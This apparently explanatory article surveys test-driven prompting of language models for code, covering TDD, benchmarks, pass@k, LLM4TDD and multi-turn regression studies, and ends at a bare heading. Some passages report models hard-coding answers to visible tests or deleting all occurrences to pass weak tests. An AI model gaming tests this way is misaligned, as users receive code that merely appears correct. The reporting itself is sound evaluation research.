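# Test-driven prompting of language models for code generation

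## Test-driven development and how code models are measured

Test-driven prompting is a way of getting a language model to write code by giving it tests. The user supplements or replaces the usual prose description of a function with a few executable tests, each specifying the output the function must return for a given input. Software then runs the model's code against those tests and, when one fails, usually sends the failure back to the model and asks for a revision. The method takes its name and general shape from test-driven development, which human programmers took up from the mid-1990s. Researchers measure test-driven prompting with benchmarks, collections of programming tasks in which tests also decide whether a finished program counts as correct. Because tests can both guide the model and grade its code, it matters a good deal whether a study keeps the two uses separate.

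### Writing the test first

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs a function on an input and checks the result against an expected output. The check is an assertion, a statement that raises an error if a condition is false. In Python, `assert add(2, 3) == 5` runs `add` on 2 and 3 and raises an error unless the result is 5.

In test-driven development, the programmer writes the test before the code. In Kent Beck's *Canon TDD*, the programmer first lists the behaviours the change should cover. They then turn exactly one item into a runnable test, change the code until that test and all earlier ones pass, tidy the design if needed, and repeat with another item until the list is empty. Programmers call this loop red-green-refactor, after the colours that testing tools show for failing and passing tests. Refactoring means improving the code's structure without changing its behaviour.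 The steps are tiny, and Shore, in *AoAD2 Practice*, wants feedback within a minute or two.

Beck thinks it is a mistake to turn the whole list into tests at the start, because passing one test may make the programmer reverse a decision that the other tests depend on. He also thinks the order of the tests can change the final program. In his book *Test Driven Development* (2002), he advises picking a test that will teach the programmer something and that the programmer is confident of passing. Beck says he rediscovered the method between 1994, when he wrote the testing framework SUnit, and October 1995, when he demonstrated it at a conference.

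A calculator shows the cycle at its smallest. The example comes from Piya and Sullivan (2023), in *LLM4TDD*, who had ChatGPT write functions from one test at a time. The programmer starts with the test `add(2, 3) == 5`. The least code that passes is this:

```python
def add(x, y):
    return 5
```

A function that always returns 5 follows the rule of adding just enough code to pass. The programmer then adds the test `add(-2, 3) == 1`, which this function fails, and rewrites the body as `return x + y`.

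The two tests don't strictly require that rewrite. Both use 3 as the second argument, so `return x + 3` also passes them, as does a function that returns 5 when `x` is 2 and 1 otherwise. A third test, `add(2, 10) == 12`, rules out both of these functions, but many other incorrect ones would still pass. Adding more tests can't eliminate them all, because for any finite list of inputs someone can write a program that looks up the listed answers and does anything on other inputs. Tests are a partial specification, where a specification is any statement of what a program should do. They exclude some programs, and something other than the tests has to determine the choice among the rest. A human programmer picks `x + y` because the function is named `add` and she knows what addition is.

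### Programs from examples, before language models

Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, faced this choice long before language models could write code. In programming by example, one branch of the field, the user supplies pairs of inputs and outputs, and a search procedure looks for a program that turns each input into its output. The branch's best-known product is FlashFill, a feature of Excel 2013 that reformats text from a few examples.

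Most such systems ignored the order of the examples. Perelman, Gulwani and colleagues, in *Test-Driven Synthesis* (2014), borrowed the idea of ordering them from test-driven development. Their system reads examples one at a time, from simple to hard, and keeps a program that passes all the examples so far. When the program fails a new example, the system removes one piece of the program at a time and searches for a replacement. It builds candidates from small to large, using pieces of the old program and the elements of a small programming language defined by an expert.

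Suppose the user wants a program that returns the first letter of the second word of a name, as a capital. The first example maps "Sam Smith" to "S". The smallest program that fits returns the first character of the whole string, which is right only because both words begin with S. That program fails on the second example, "Amy Smith" with the answer "S", so the system keeps the code that takes a first character and applies it to the second word instead. The third example, "jane doe" with the answer "D", requires a capital, so the system adds a conversion to upper case.

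This system chooses between programs by preferring small ones with few conditional branches. It may add a branch only after a search without one has failed, since otherwise it could satisfy every example by giving each its own branch. Perelman and colleagues acknowledge that successful synthesis guarantees only that the program satisfies the examples, and that only the user can judge whether it does what the user wanted.

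They also tried the system on 172 puzzles from Pex4Fun, a game in which the player reconstructs a secret function. After each wrong guess, a testing tool supplies an input for which the guess and the secret function give different outputs. The system solved 72 puzzles, though for 12 of those the researchers had to write the sequence of examples by hand. When they shuffled these 12 sequences at random, more than half of the attempts still succeeded after mild reordering, but heavy reordering made the search fail or run much slower. Order mattered much less on the other 60 puzzles, and the system still solved 51 of them with the examples in reverse. So Beck's hunch about order held for this system, mainly on the harder programs.

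A language model has no explicit rule favoring short programs. Which passing program it writes depends on its training on large amounts of human code and prose, and on the rest of the prompt, such as a function's name. This lets it write `x + y` immediately, but also makes its output harder to predict than that of a search with a stated rule.

### Visible tests, hidden tests and the oracle

The model sees visible tests while it works, either in its prompt or through error messages, while hidden tests are used only to judge the finished program. Tests specify a program's behaviour only partially, so passing the visible ones is weak evidence that the program handles other inputs correctly. Hidden tests are meant to provide better evidence. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 87 research and supporting records,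 makes the same distinction. A visible example can clarify an ambiguous requirement, and a failing assertion can point to behaviour that has to change, whereas hidden tests determine what the reported score measures.

Every test also needs an expected output, and whatever determines that output is called the test oracle. For `add` the oracle is arithmetic, in Pex4Fun it is the secret function, and for a company's refund policy it may be one person in accounts. Liang and colleagues record who proposes a test's input separately from who determines its output. A label such as "model-generated test" doesn't distinguish between a model that invented only the inputs, with a trusted reference program supplying the outputs, and a model that guessed the outputs as well.

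### Pass rates

The usual scores are pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k, the share for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Take a single task on which each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

With p = 0.2, ten attempts give about 0.89.

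The formula applies to a single task, while a benchmark's score is an average over all its tasks. Putting the benchmark's average pass rate into the formula can greatly overestimate the score for multiple attempts. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 50%, but the formula with p = 0.5 gives a pass@10 of 99.9%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, which solved 28.8% of the paper's tasks with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. The formula with p = 0.288 predicts practically 100% for a hundred attempts, but the actual score was lower because Codex had almost no chance of solving many of the tasks.

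Nobody knows p exactly, so Chen and colleagues generate n programs for each task (they used 200), count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all wrong. Estimating p as c/n and using the simpler formula underestimates pass@k on average. For example, when p = 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75. With two generated programs per task, the simpler formula averages 0.625, while the formula with combinations averages 0.75.

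A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which of the k programs is correct. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters with Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of tasks with one attempt. With a hundred attempts per task, it solved 44.5% when the researchers kept the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability, and 77.5% when they kept one that passed the unit tests. They used the same tests to select programs and to score them, so the last figure is an upper limit. Even so, running tests on many separate attempts raised the score by about 40 points without the model revising any program.

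### Four benchmarks

Chen and colleagues released their tasks as HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each prompt contains a function's first line and a short description, often with an example or two, and hidden tests check the model's code. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python tasks. Each has a description, usually one sentence long, and three assertions. In the original set-up, the prompt includes all three assertions and the same three check the program, so there are no hidden tests.

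*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) gathers problems from programming contests and records their release dates, so that researchers can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. The model sees the problem statement and example tests, and researchers then run its code on hidden tests, about 17 per problem. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses whole codebases, with 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model receives the codebase and one report or request, and must change the code to address it. Researchers check the change with hidden tests from the developers' own fix, at least one of which fails before that fix and passes after it. They also run further tests, a median of 51 per task, to check that existing behaviour still works.

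### Wrong programs that passed

One MBPP task is to write a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Its tests use "hello" with "l", "abcda" with "a" and "PHP" with "P". The character never occurs more than twice in these strings, so every solution from Austin and colleagues' best model passed by deleting all occurrences. The researchers then wrote tougher tests for a sample of 50 tasks. The model had solved 33 of them under the original tests but only 29 under the tougher ones, so the researchers estimated that about 12% of the solutions they had counted as correct were wrong. A few programs just special-cased the inputs in the visible assertions.

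HumanEval had the same weakness, even with hidden tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system that adds tests automatically. EvalPlus gives ChatGPT the reference solution and has it generate around 30 inputs per task. It then randomly alters these inputs according to their data types to make about a thousand more, for example by adding one to a number, repeating an item in a list or dropping part of a string. The reference solution is the oracle, so a program fails if its output differs from the reference solution's on any input. The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per task, up from 9.6.

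GPT-4's score with a single attempt fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that had counted as correct was wrong, close to the estimate for MBPP two years earlier. Some errors were subtle. For example, ChatGPT's function for returning the sorted common elements of two lists sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a Python type that keeps no order. The original tests missed the mistake because their small numbers happened to come out sorted anyway, but a test with two copies of the list 6, 8, 1 exposed it. Rankings also changed. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+.

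Liu and colleagues cut the enlarged suite to about 16 tests per task, chosen largely for catching wrong programs that other models had written. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the smaller suite, within two points of its score on the full one, so the number of tests was not the main reason the enlarged suite was stricter.

Liu and colleagues also found that 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, 11% of the total, were defective. One, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. Testing against a reference like this would have failed correct programs, so they had to rewrite the references before relying on them.

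### Which benchmarks are still hard

Current models have largely solved HumanEval and MBPP. Jain and colleagues called both insufficient in 2024, when some smaller models matched GPT-4 on HumanEval but fell well behind it on newer contest problems. The original problems in their benchmark, LiveCodeBench, date from 2023 and 2024 and are no longer hard for the best models either. They had left out the hardest contest problems because models at the time scored close to zero on them.

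Claude 2, the best model on SWE-bench in 2023, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen the tasks for faults and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on that subset was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct programs. One task's tests import a function whose name is not in the problem description. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks among the 500, so a model working only from the descriptions could hardly score much above 84%, about three points above the best score.

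GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the human fixes from memory, which means they had seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, one of the successors that *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists as harder and longer. Researchers still use the older benchmarks to compare prompts, where the difference between two conditions matters more than the absolute score. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for instance, measures every condition by pass@1 on HumanEval+.

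## Giving the model one test at a time

The most direct way to apply test-driven development to a language model is for a person to supply one test, have the model write code to pass it, and then supply the next. Piya and Sullivan called this procedure LLM4TDD. They argued that a test is easier to write than the code it checks, because the programmer needs only an input and its correct output. They also hoped that developers would trust a program more after watching it develop test by test. Their results come from an early ChatGPT model and are a poor guide to what current models can do, but they show in detail how the procedure goes wrong. They leave open whether a model does better with a specification in pieces or all at once, which later researchers have studied with better controls.

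### The procedure

The programmer prepares a list of tests and an editor that can run them. An outer loop adds a test, and an inner loop reports failures until the code passes every test so far:

```
visible_tests = []
for test in prepared_tests:                  # outer loop
    add test to visible_tests
    send test to the model and get code
    while code fails any of visible_tests:   # inner loop
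        if code is almost the same as before:
            send a hint, or give up if hints keep failing
        else:
            report which test is failing
        get revised code
```

The opening prompt contains an instruction to use test-driven development, the function's name and signature (its inputs and their types), the first test, a request to explain each change, and an invitation to ask about constraints or edge cases. It doesn't include a description of the problem, so the signature and the tests are the whole specification.

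When a test fails, the user sends the model a short message that identifies the test and asks for code that passes all the tests. The message leaves out the error and the wrong output. If the model then returns nearly the same code, the user points this out and asks it to review the tests. If that doesn't work either, the user suggests a data structure. Piya and Sullivan gave up on a problem when the model returned the same code more than three more times, since any further hint would have meant writing the program themselves. They used one chat session for each problem, so every earlier test, draft and message stayed in the model's context.

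### Seventy LeetCode problems

Piya and Sullivan tried the procedure with ChatGPT-3.5 on 70 programming puzzles from the website LeetCode, using the site's own tests for judging solutions as the hidden tests. ChatGPT solved 62 of the 70 problems, or 89%. On three of the other eight, its code passed every visible test but failed LeetCode's, and on the remaining five it got stuck repeating itself. The procedure took an average of eight prompts for every five tests, compared with the five it would have taken if ChatGPT had passed each new test on the first try.

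ChatGPT needed the extra prompts for two reasons. On 27 problems, it kept returning the same faulty code with trivial changes, such as removing a variable. This is anchoring, a tendency to make small edits to a failed program that needs a different approach. On 23 problems, its code passed a new test but failed one it had passed before, which is a regression. One of these problems was to remove the invalid parentheses from a string. An early version correctly returned "a(b)c" unchanged, but a later revision failed that test.

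| Difficulty | Problems | Repeated faulty code | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 8 (32%) | 6 (24%) |
| Medium | 24 | 13 (54%) | 14 (58%) |
| Hard | 21 | 6 (29%) | 3 (14%) |
| All | 70 | 27 (39%) | 23 (33%) |

Strangely, the medium problems caused the most trouble and the hard ones the least. Piya and Sullivan suggest this is because medium problems combine complex algorithms with artificial, puzzle-like goals, but that doesn't explain much, since many hard problems do too. To check whether ChatGPT was repeating popular wrong answers from the internet, they compared the repeated code for ten problems with posts on discussion forums and found only minor similarities.

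A person helped with some of the 62 successes. ChatGPT never got stuck on 43 of the problems, and at most three of those were failures. So it solved between 40 and 43 problems, about 60%, without a hint. The first kind of hint only points out that the code hasn't changed, so software could send it automatically. The second kind, suggesting a data structure, has to come from someone who already has some idea of the solution. Piya and Sullivan don't report how many problems needed the second kind, so a fully automatic version of their loop would have solved between 57% and 89% of the problems.

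### Three tests, several functions

A model given only tests can infer the wrong task, as ChatGPT did with LeetCode problem 768. The task is to find the largest number of chunks an array can be cut into so that sorting each chunk separately sorts the whole array. For `[2,1,3,4,4]` the answer is 4, because the array splits into `[2,1]`, `[3]`, `[4]` and `[4]`. ChatGPT received only inputs and outputs. After the first test it guessed that the function should return the smallest value in the array, and after the second that it should count the distinct values.

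| Guess | `[5,4,3,2,1]` → 1 | `[2,1,3,4,4]` → 4 | `[0,0,1,1,1]` → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest value | 1, passes | 1, fails | 0, fails |
| Number of distinct values | 5, fails | 4, passes | 2, fails |
| Number of sortable chunks | 1, passes | 4, passes | 5, passes |

The first guess was reasonable, since one test could hardly have suggested chunks. The second guess, counting distinct values, was a worse mistake. The array in the first test has five distinct values, so that test had already ruled the guess out. ChatGPT still counted distinct values after the third test, although `[0,0,1,1,1]` has only two. Piya and Sullivan treat the whole episode as a case of ambiguous tests and advise programmers to avoid inputs and outputs that would fit several functions. That is good advice for the first test, but the second guess went wrong because ChatGPT fitted its code to the newest test and neglected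 the older one.

Even all three tests don't single out the right function. Suppose a program counts the neighbouring pairs in which the second number is at least as large as the first, then adds one. It returns 1, 4 and 5 on these arrays, so it passes. On `[2,3,1]` it returns 2, but the correct answer is 1, because the final 1 has to move to the front. A model that wrote this program would get no failure message, and the loop would end. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) treats the repair loop as a form of Thompson sampling, a method that tries options in proportion to how likely each is to be best on the evidence so far. Part of its bound on the loop's losses comes from the ambiguity of the task, and better feedback can't reduce that part.

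The order of the tests doesn't affect which programs they rule out. If P(t) is the set of programs that pass test t, then the programs that pass all three tests are

**P(t₁) ∩ P(t₂) ∩ P(t₃)**

and this set is the same whether the tests arrive one by one, in reverse or together. Only the model's path to a program can differ. A model that saw all three tests at the start would have had no reason to propose the smallest value.

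Giving the model one test at a time lets the programmer choose each test after seeing the latest code. If the code counts distinct values, she can pick an input for which that gives the wrong answer. The testing tool in Pex4Fun picked such an input after every wrong guess. Piya and Sullivan mostly prepared their tests in advance, so their results don't show how much a programmer could gain by choosing tests this way.

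### Test format, test source and function names

Piya and Sullivan also compared three ways of presenting the tests on ten problems, counting the prompts ChatGPT needed to reach a correct solution. By default, they sent each test separately, as code. When they described the tests in plain text instead, ChatGPT needed 2.0 times as many prompts. It often left parts of the function as to-do comments, or wrote a chain of if-statements that returned the answers listed in the tests.

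In the third format, Piya and Sullivan merged all the tests so far into a single test with a growing list of assertions. They hoped this would remind ChatGPT of the earlier tests, but regressions were just as common, and the merged test took 1.5 times as many prompts as separate tests. A merged test stops at its first failing assertion, so it hides whether the later ones pass. The averages are rough. They report that plain text took 1.67 times as many prompts as the merged test, but their other two ratios imply about 1.33.

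Tests written by hand worked better than generated ones. Piya and Sullivan wrote theirs by dividing the possible inputs into classes and covering each class. For a function that moves zeros to the end of an array, for example, they distinguished arrays with and without zeros, and empty, single-item and longer arrays. Suites from Pynguin, a tool that generates Python tests automatically, took twice as many prompts as the hand-written ones across 15 problems, and 2.5 times as many on the hard problems. Pynguin chooses inputs that run as much of an existing program's code as possible. Those inputs may not make the program's purpose clear, which may be why they helped ChatGPT less.

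In a comparison of 18 problems, those with integer inputs took about 1.2 times as many prompts as those with string inputs. Many different calculations can turn one integer into another, while some strings make the purpose clear. For example, ChatGPT guessed from the input "IV" and the output 4 that it should convert Roman numerals.

A function's name could make ChatGPT ignore the test. When Piya and Sullivan combined a test for problem 768 with the function name `findMedianSortedArrays`, ChatGPT wrote code to find a median. They therefore recommend neutral function names, though they found descriptive test names harmless. But their experiment used misleading names, so it doesn't show that an accurate name like `add` is harmful.

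Piya and Sullivan's neutral names had another flaw, because they included LeetCode's problem numbers. Given only the name `code234` and the types of its input and output, ChatGPT correctly guessed what the function should do and produced LeetCode's first example as a test. Piya and Sullivan looked at eight problems, four of them newer than ChatGPT's training data, and concluded that this was probably a lucky guess. But eight problems are too few to rule out that ChatGPT's memory of the problems contributed to the 62 successes.

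Because so much depended on the tests, Piya, Samadi and Sullivan (2025) wrote a follow-up, *Is More or Less Automation Better?*, on how different ways of generating tests affect the quality of the code and the effort of running the procedure.

A larger gap in the original study is that ChatGPT never received all the separate tests at once, so the study can't show whether giving them one at a time helped. The merged test doesn't provide that comparison, because it also grew by one assertion at a time.

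### The same task in pieces or all at once

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, made this comparison with prose requirements instead of tests. They split each of 600 instructions, covering six kinds of task, into pieces. The first piece states the general aim, and each later piece adds one detail. One maths problem starts with the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later pieces add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The code task has 100 Python functions, 45 from HumanEval and 55 from LiveCodeBench, according to *SeDT* (2026), which reuses the dataset.

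Each model worked on every task in three conditions. It received the original instruction in one message, reworded pieces of the instruction as a bulleted list in one message, or the same pieces spread over a conversation. In the conversations, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, and the researchers didn't tell the tested model that more information was coming. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The bulleted list controls for the rewording. It contains the same pieces as the conversation, so any difference between those two conditions comes from how the model received the information.

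Across all six tasks, the 15 models scored 39% lower in conversation than with the original instruction. With the bulleted list they kept 95.1% of their original performance. Here are the code scores for six of the models, with the average for all 15:

| Model | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
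| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| o3 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 52.7% | 51.6% |
| Average of 15 models | 72.1% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

The average score on code fell by about 21 points, of which 6 or 7 came from rewording the instruction and 15 from spreading it over a conversation. The split varied widely between models. Almost all of Llama 3.3's loss came from the rewording, while Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the rewording well but lost 28 points to the conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026), which describes a method for training small models to handle such conversations, also treats the score with all the pieces in a single message as the ceiling, because that message contains the same information as the conversation.

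Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. When Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times, a model's best runs were only 16% worse in conversation than with the full instruction, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. In a separate experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when an instruction was split in two, but splitting it further, into as many as eight pieces, made little difference.

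Laban and colleagues attribute the losses partly to models answering too early. A model fills the gaps in the first message with assumptions, writes a complete solution, and then relies too heavily on it when new details arrive. Giving the model one test at a time forces it to answer early, because it has to write a complete function after the first test. ChatGPT's attempts at problem 768 followed a similar pattern.

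A failing test shows a model that its answer is wrong, but nothing in these conversations did so when the model misunderstood a requirement. The 15 points could therefore overstate what a model would lose by receiving tests one at a time. But Laban and colleagues' scoring favoured the conversations, because they ended each one at the first correct answer. The model got several attempts and couldn't spoil a correct program later. *SeDT* points out that this matters particularly for code, where a program written from partial information may already be right.

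Repeating the requirements helped only somewhat. In one variant, every message restated all the earlier pieces before adding a new one, much as Piya and Sullivan's merged test repeated all the earlier assertions. This raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks, including code, from 59.1 to 65.3. In another variant, the conversation ended with one message that listed everything, and GPT-4o scored 76.6. It scored 90.9 when the full list came in the first message. GPT-4o received the complete list in both cases, so the earlier conversation still lowered its score by about 14 points.

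### Newer models and their earlier answers

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss fell from 39% to 33%. The improvement was largest on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested five models on the same tasks and scored only the final answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored lower on average in the conversation than with the original instruction, with losses that ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. The losses on code differed widely between models. The study didn't include the bulleted list, so part of these losses may again come from rewording.

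They also tested whether a model's own earlier answers cause the problem. They took finished conversations, replaced everything the model had said before its final answer with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write that answer again. Scores rose by 0.223 on a task that involves calling software tools but fell by 0.133 on code, where four of the five models did worse. So on average, the earlier code drafts contained work that the models needed.

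Some drafts were still harmful. Li and colleagues selected 157 failed conversations from the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, all on problems the model could solve when given the full instruction. In 48% of them, replacing one earlier answer and replaying the rest led to a correct result. Some of these conversations would have succeeded on a rerun anyway, because the models didn't always behave the same way twice. But in a smaller check with Qwen3-14B, replacing an answer did better on average than replaying the conversation unchanged.

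These findings are compatible with those of Laban and colleagues. Deleting the drafts from a conversation leaves the requirements scattered over many messages, while starting a new conversation with the full list removes the drafts and puts the requirements in one place. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when given the full list in a new conversation.

### Old tests and new requirements

A test-driven loop can also rerun all the earlier tests whenever the code changes. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*. They had six models write a function for each of 542 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. They then made seven more requests, such as to validate the inputs, accept numbers written as text, store past results, or turn the function into a class. Each time, they told the model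 to preserve what already worked, and they reran the original tests after every turn.

All six models passed fewer of the original tests at the end than at the start. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 76.1% to 31.6%. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had worked. Four of the researchers classified 384 failures by hand and attributed 56% to conflicts between new and old code and only 21% to forgetting an earlier requirement. The most common conflict was a new validation check that rejected inputs the function was supposed to accept.

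Reminders should therefore help little, which matches the results for DeepSeek-V3. Its score fell by 11.8 points between the first turn and the last without help, and by 11.1 when every request began with a summary of the earlier ones. Ma and colleagues also tried running the tests after each turn. If the model's new code passed fewer tests than before, they sent it the last passing version, told it how many tests had failed, and gave it one more try. With this check, DeepSeek-V3's score fell by only 3.2 points. The same tests triggered the retries and determined the score, so the result shows only that the check protects tested behaviour.

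LLM4TDD also reruns the earlier tests, but after a regression it asks the model to fix the broken version instead of returning to one that worked. Ma and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches, and their models date from 2025 or earlier. More recent coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs by themselves, still struggle to build on their own work. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), a benchmark where requirements and tests accumulate over several rounds, most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they started a round from a correct reference codebase than when they continued from their own. The best agents mostly failed on corrections and regressions.

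### An agent that writes its own tests

A coding agent can go through the whole test-driven cycle by itself. In *TDD inside the agent loop*, a Thoughtworks developer describes a small trial of this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent built three small programs from complete written requirements. In some runs it had instructions to write one failing test at a time and just enough code to pass it, and in others it could choose its own approach. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the results without being told how the agent had produced them.

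The test-driven programs were no better than those written without test-driven instructions. On the small and medium tasks, the programs written without the instructions usually took the top two places, though a test-driven program came first once, after the developer had emphasized design and refactoring more. On the largest task, the two programs written without the instructions came first and last. The test-driven runs processed 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. The difference in price was smaller, because most of the extra tokens came from rereading the same conversation, which is cheap.

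One batch included two runs in which the agent wrote tests first but didn't have to alternate between one test and a little code. The programs from those runs ranked second and fifth out of six, while the two built one test at a time ranked fourth and sixth. Building one test at a time also used more than four times as many tokens. This is close to the comparison LLM4TDD lacked, but two programs per method are very weak evidence. The three batches for the medium task also reused the same two freely written programs, so their results aren't independent.

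Opus's analysis of the session records suggested a reason for the ranking. Agents working freely designed the whole program before writing any of it. In the test-driven runs, the first test tended to fix the design, the agent rarely revisited it, and behaviour the agent hadn't thought to test was missing from the program. The agent had the full requirements from the start in every run, so a lack of information can't explain these problems, and working in small steps seems to have been enough to cause them.

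### When to add tests one at a time

The best argument for adding tests gradually is that people often don't know everything they want at the start. Seeing a program misbehave can remind someone of a rule they forgot to mention. A test chosen in response is certain to expose a fault in the current code, while one from a prepared list may pass immediately and add nothing. Small changes are also easier for a person to check, though this matters less when an agent works alone. Long prompts have drawbacks too. *Tests as Prompt* (2025), which presents a benchmark for writing code from tests, describes models as vulnerable to long instructions in code.

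These points don't justify holding back tests that already exist. Holding them back takes more prompts and hides information from the model while it makes its first and most influential decisions. The evidence that this worsens results is indirect, since Laban and colleagues split up prose rather than tests and gave no execution feedback. A direct experiment would give one model the same separate tests all at once and one at a time, with the same number of attempts, and judge the programs with hidden tests.

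Until someone runs that experiment, the sensible default is to put all the known tests in the first prompt, add another whenever the code does something wrong, and rerun the whole set after every change. If the model keeps repeating a bad early guess, the results for GPT-4o suggest starting a new conversation with all the tests instead of sending another correction.

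## What a model takes from tests in its prompt

Suppose a prompt contains the description "Remove duplicates from a list" and the test `dedup([3, 1, 3, 2]) == [3, 1, 2]`. The description doesn't specify the order of the result, but the test shows that values stay in the order they first appeared. It also shows that the function takes a list of integers and returns a list. The test may instead help simply by making the task look like an exercise from the model's training data, so that the model writes the familiar solution.

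A higher pass rate doesn't show which of these happened, but the difference matters to a programmer choosing tests. If the model lacks only the format, any valid call to the function is enough. If it lacks a rule, the programmer has to find an input for which the possible rules give different outputs and work out which output is right. A model that relies on familiar solutions may write one even when the test's expected output contradicts it.

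### Description, then tests, then repairs

Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Test-Driven Development for Code Generation*, made an early attempt to measure how much tests add to a description. They ran the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo through a pipeline called TGen, in which a problem reaches the next stage only if the model has failed it so far:

1. The model writes a program from the description alone.
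2. It writes a new program from the description and all the visible tests.
3. It repairs the failed program for up to five rounds. In each round, one prompt has GPT-4 explain what to fix without writing any code, and another has it write the revised program.

To keep tests out of the first stage, the researchers removed examples from the problem descriptions. They used 399 MBPP problems, all 164 HumanEval problems, and 1,100 problems from the contest site CodeChef, 100 at each of 11 difficulty levels. The table gives the share of problems solved after each stage, judged with hidden tests.

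| Stage | MBPP | HumanEval | CodeChef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 69.7% | 78.7% | 23.0% |
| Tests added | 82.5% | 87.8% | 26.1% |
| After repair | 87.7% | 93.3% | 30.3% |

With tests in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 51 of the 121 MBPP problems it had failed when given only the description, and 15 of the 35 on HumanEval. On CodeChef it solved only 34 of 847. Contest problems come with long, exact statements, so the usual difficulty is finding an algorithm, and a few tests don't supply one. Mathews and Nagappan think the MBPP problems, which have one-sentence descriptions, are hard more because they are vague than because they are complex.

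The repair loop solved another 21 problems on MBPP, 9 on HumanEval and 46 on CodeChef. On MBPP, 11 of the 21 needed one round and 7 needed two, and no problem on MBPP or HumanEval needed the fifth. To save space, the prompt that produced the advice didn't include earlier rounds, and the advice tended to become repetitive after three or four rounds. Among the CodeChef problems GPT-4 could solve, the harder ones more often needed repair. Most of the hardest CodeChef problems stayed unsolved even after repair.

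On CodeChef, passing the visible tests was weak evidence that a program was correct. GPT-4's programs passed the visible tests for 581 problems, but only 333 of those programs also passed the site's hidden tests, so 43% were wrong.

When Mathews and Nagappan reviewed the problems where tests had helped, they found programs with the right logic but the wrong function signature, outputs of the wrong type, misapplied formulas and missed edge cases. So the tests supplied both the expected format and the rules of the problem, though nobody counted how often each was what the model had lacked.

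They also varied the number of tests, this time without repair. On HumanEval the score was still rising at four tests, while on MBPP it had begun to dip by the third. Given more tests, GPT-4 failed some problems it had solved with fewer. The first test alone ran every line of the reference solution on 92.4% of MBPP problems and 75% of HumanEval problems. Since further tests still helped on HumanEval, line coverage is a poor guide to what a model can learn from a test.

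A weaker model, Meta's open Llama 3 70B, gained more. Its score rose from 46.4% to 75.9% on MBPP and from 62.2% to 75.6% on HumanEval when its prompt included the tests.

These gains probably overstate the effect of the tests, because the second stage also gave the model another attempt. If a new attempt with an irrelevant change to the prompt would have solved one in five of the 121 failed MBPP problems, about 24 of the 51 extra successes would have had nothing to do with the tests. The pipeline also couldn't detect any harm from the tests, since it never reran the problems that GPT-4 had solved from the description. In their survey, Liang and colleagues point out more generally that the difference between scores with and without tests can reflect extra computation, selection among programs and feedback as well as added information.

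### Inputs without answers

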